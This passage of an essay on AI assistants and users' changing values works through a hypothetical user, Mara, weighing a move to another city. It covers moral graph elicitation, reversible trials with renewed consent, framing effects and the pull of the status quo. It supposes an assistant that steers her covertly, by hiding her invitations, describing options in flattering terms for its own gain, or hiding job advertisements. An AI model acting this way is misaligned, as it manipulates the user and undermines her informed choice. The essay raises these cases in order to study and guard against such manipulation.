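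The idea behind the arrows comes largely from the philosopher Charles Taylor. He argued that people can recognise one outlook as better than another, even without a final standard for ranking all outlooks, if moving to it corrects an error or supplies something the old outlook missed. He called such a move an epistemic gain. In the homework case, participants saw a move from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity as a gain, because curiosity served the sense of achievement that discipline had been meant to produce. They saw a move from curiosity to a healthy family environment as a change of subject rather than a gain.

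In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. The arrows formed only one small loop, so people's judgements were mostly consistent. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could check this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the change runs the other way.

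The stories also explain why the new value is better, but they don't test whether it matters how the person came to hold it. A story in which Mara learns to care less about old friends and more about new beginnings could fit both of her routes. Researchers could adapt the method by keeping the two values fixed and varying the cause of the change. In one version, Mara would change her mind after a trial stay, and in the other, after her assistant hid her invitations. If people called the first change a gain and the second a loss, the difference would reflect how they judged the path.

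Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, build moral graphs into a broader, still mostly theoretical programme that covers institutions as well as AI systems. They argue that a bare ranking of preferences can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from an arbitrary change of taste, because it contains no reasons. They want structured descriptions of values, which they call thick models. One way to build these is to accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one. They also propose assistants that help people work out what they care about, for instance by asking whether someone who wants to be healthy is after vitality or better test results. They leave open the question that matters most for Mara, which is how to tell whether such an assistant is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating its user.

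### Trials and renewed consent

A reversible trial replaces some of the imagined comparisons with experience. Suppose there is a four in five chance that the new life will suit Mara and be worth 11.5 points, and a one in five chance that it won't and will be worth only 4. The average is still 10. If she moves outright, she gives up her flat, and going back would lose her more points than it gained. If she rents in the city for three months first, she loses 1 point on the trial and another 2.5 on completing the move, half a point more in total than if she moved outright.

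| | The city suits her (80%) | It doesn't suit her (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves outright | 11.5 − 3 = 8.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 7 |
| Rents first | 11.5 − 3.5 = 8 | 6 − 1 = 5, back at home | 7.4 |

The trial is better on average, but only because returning is free. If returning lost her more than 2 points, moving outright would be better. Ransom points out that in the standard economic model, a one-off subsidy encourages people to move, but they then stay put because they would face the same high moving costs again. So an assistant that pays only for the journey out has not offered a reversible trial. To offer one, it would also need to keep her flat available and, just as importantly, keep her in touch with her friends.

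Mara may also change during the trial, so she should set the dates for renewed consent before it begins. The best times are just before going back becomes harder, such as the day before she would give notice on her flat. At each date, the assistant should report what it has done so far, including anything it withheld, and ask whether she wants to continue and how hard it would be to go back. It should also show her what she said at the start, so that she can notice if her views have changed and explain why, since she may have good reasons.

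These dates have to come early. Kanwal and Tran cite a review of many studies confirming that people persist with failing plans because of what they have already put into them. After a year of effort, Mara might agree to continue for that reason alone.

### Burden, framing and the pull of staying

Answering all these questions takes people a lot of time. Moral graph elicitation took participants a median of 15 minutes for one question, and ordinary life involves thousands of possible routes. Asking about destinations and paths separately can reduce the number of questions. Ten destinations and ten kinds of route make 100 combinations, but ten questions about destinations and ten about routes are enough if the value of each combination is the value of the destination plus the value of the route. Where the values don't add up this way, the saving disappears.

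*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display that shows users where an AI agent's work could have gone differently. Most participants preferred it, and it made them less likely to over-rely on the agent, but it also took more mental effort. Too many choices cause fatigue, according to the paper. An assistant can therefore arrange an ordinary viewing without asking questions, which it should save for steps that are hard to undo, that it would otherwise take without the user's knowledge, or that affect other people.

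Framing is a more serious difficulty, as the delivery game showed. Kanwal and Tran go further, treating every question as an intervention that helps form the preference it measures. The subtraction gives some protection. If describing staying as "being stuck at home" adds 1 point to all three log-odds, they become 5, 2 and −3, and the differences are still 3 and 8. But subtraction doesn't protect against a flattering description of one route. If the assistant calls the covert route "simplifying your social calendar" and Mara's log-odds for it rise from −4 to −1, the difference drops from 8 to 5.

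If the assistant gains from her moving, it has an interest in flattering descriptions. Someone else should write the questions, or the assistant should describe each route in both favourable and unfavourable terms and rely only on conclusions that hold under both. On these figures the covert route scores between 2 and 5, so it scores lower than staying under either description.

The last objection is that these methods give the status quo a veto, because every question compares an option with staying, and prohibitions and renewed consent can stop a move but never start one. Suppose Mara prefers wherever she already lives by 1 point. Her three log-odds fall to 3, 0 and −5. The path costs are still 3 and 8, but her chance of choosing the open route drops from 73% to 50%.

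The assistant can estimate this pull by reversing the first question, asking Mara to imagine that she already lives in the new city and could find herself back in her old life. Without any pull, her log-odds for going back would be −4. With a pull of 1 point they are −5, compared with 3 in the forward direction. Half the difference between 3 and −5 gives the true advantage of the new life, 4 points, and the pull is the 1 point by which this exceeds her forward log-odds. But the pull may include real attachments as well as bias, so the assistant should tell Mara about it and let her decide whether to discount it.

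If she refuses, the assistant should offer another route or a trial. It should also hold staying to the same standard as moving. If it hid advertisements for jobs in the other city to keep her at home, that would be a covert route too, and a questionnaire with staying as the neutral option would not include a question about it.
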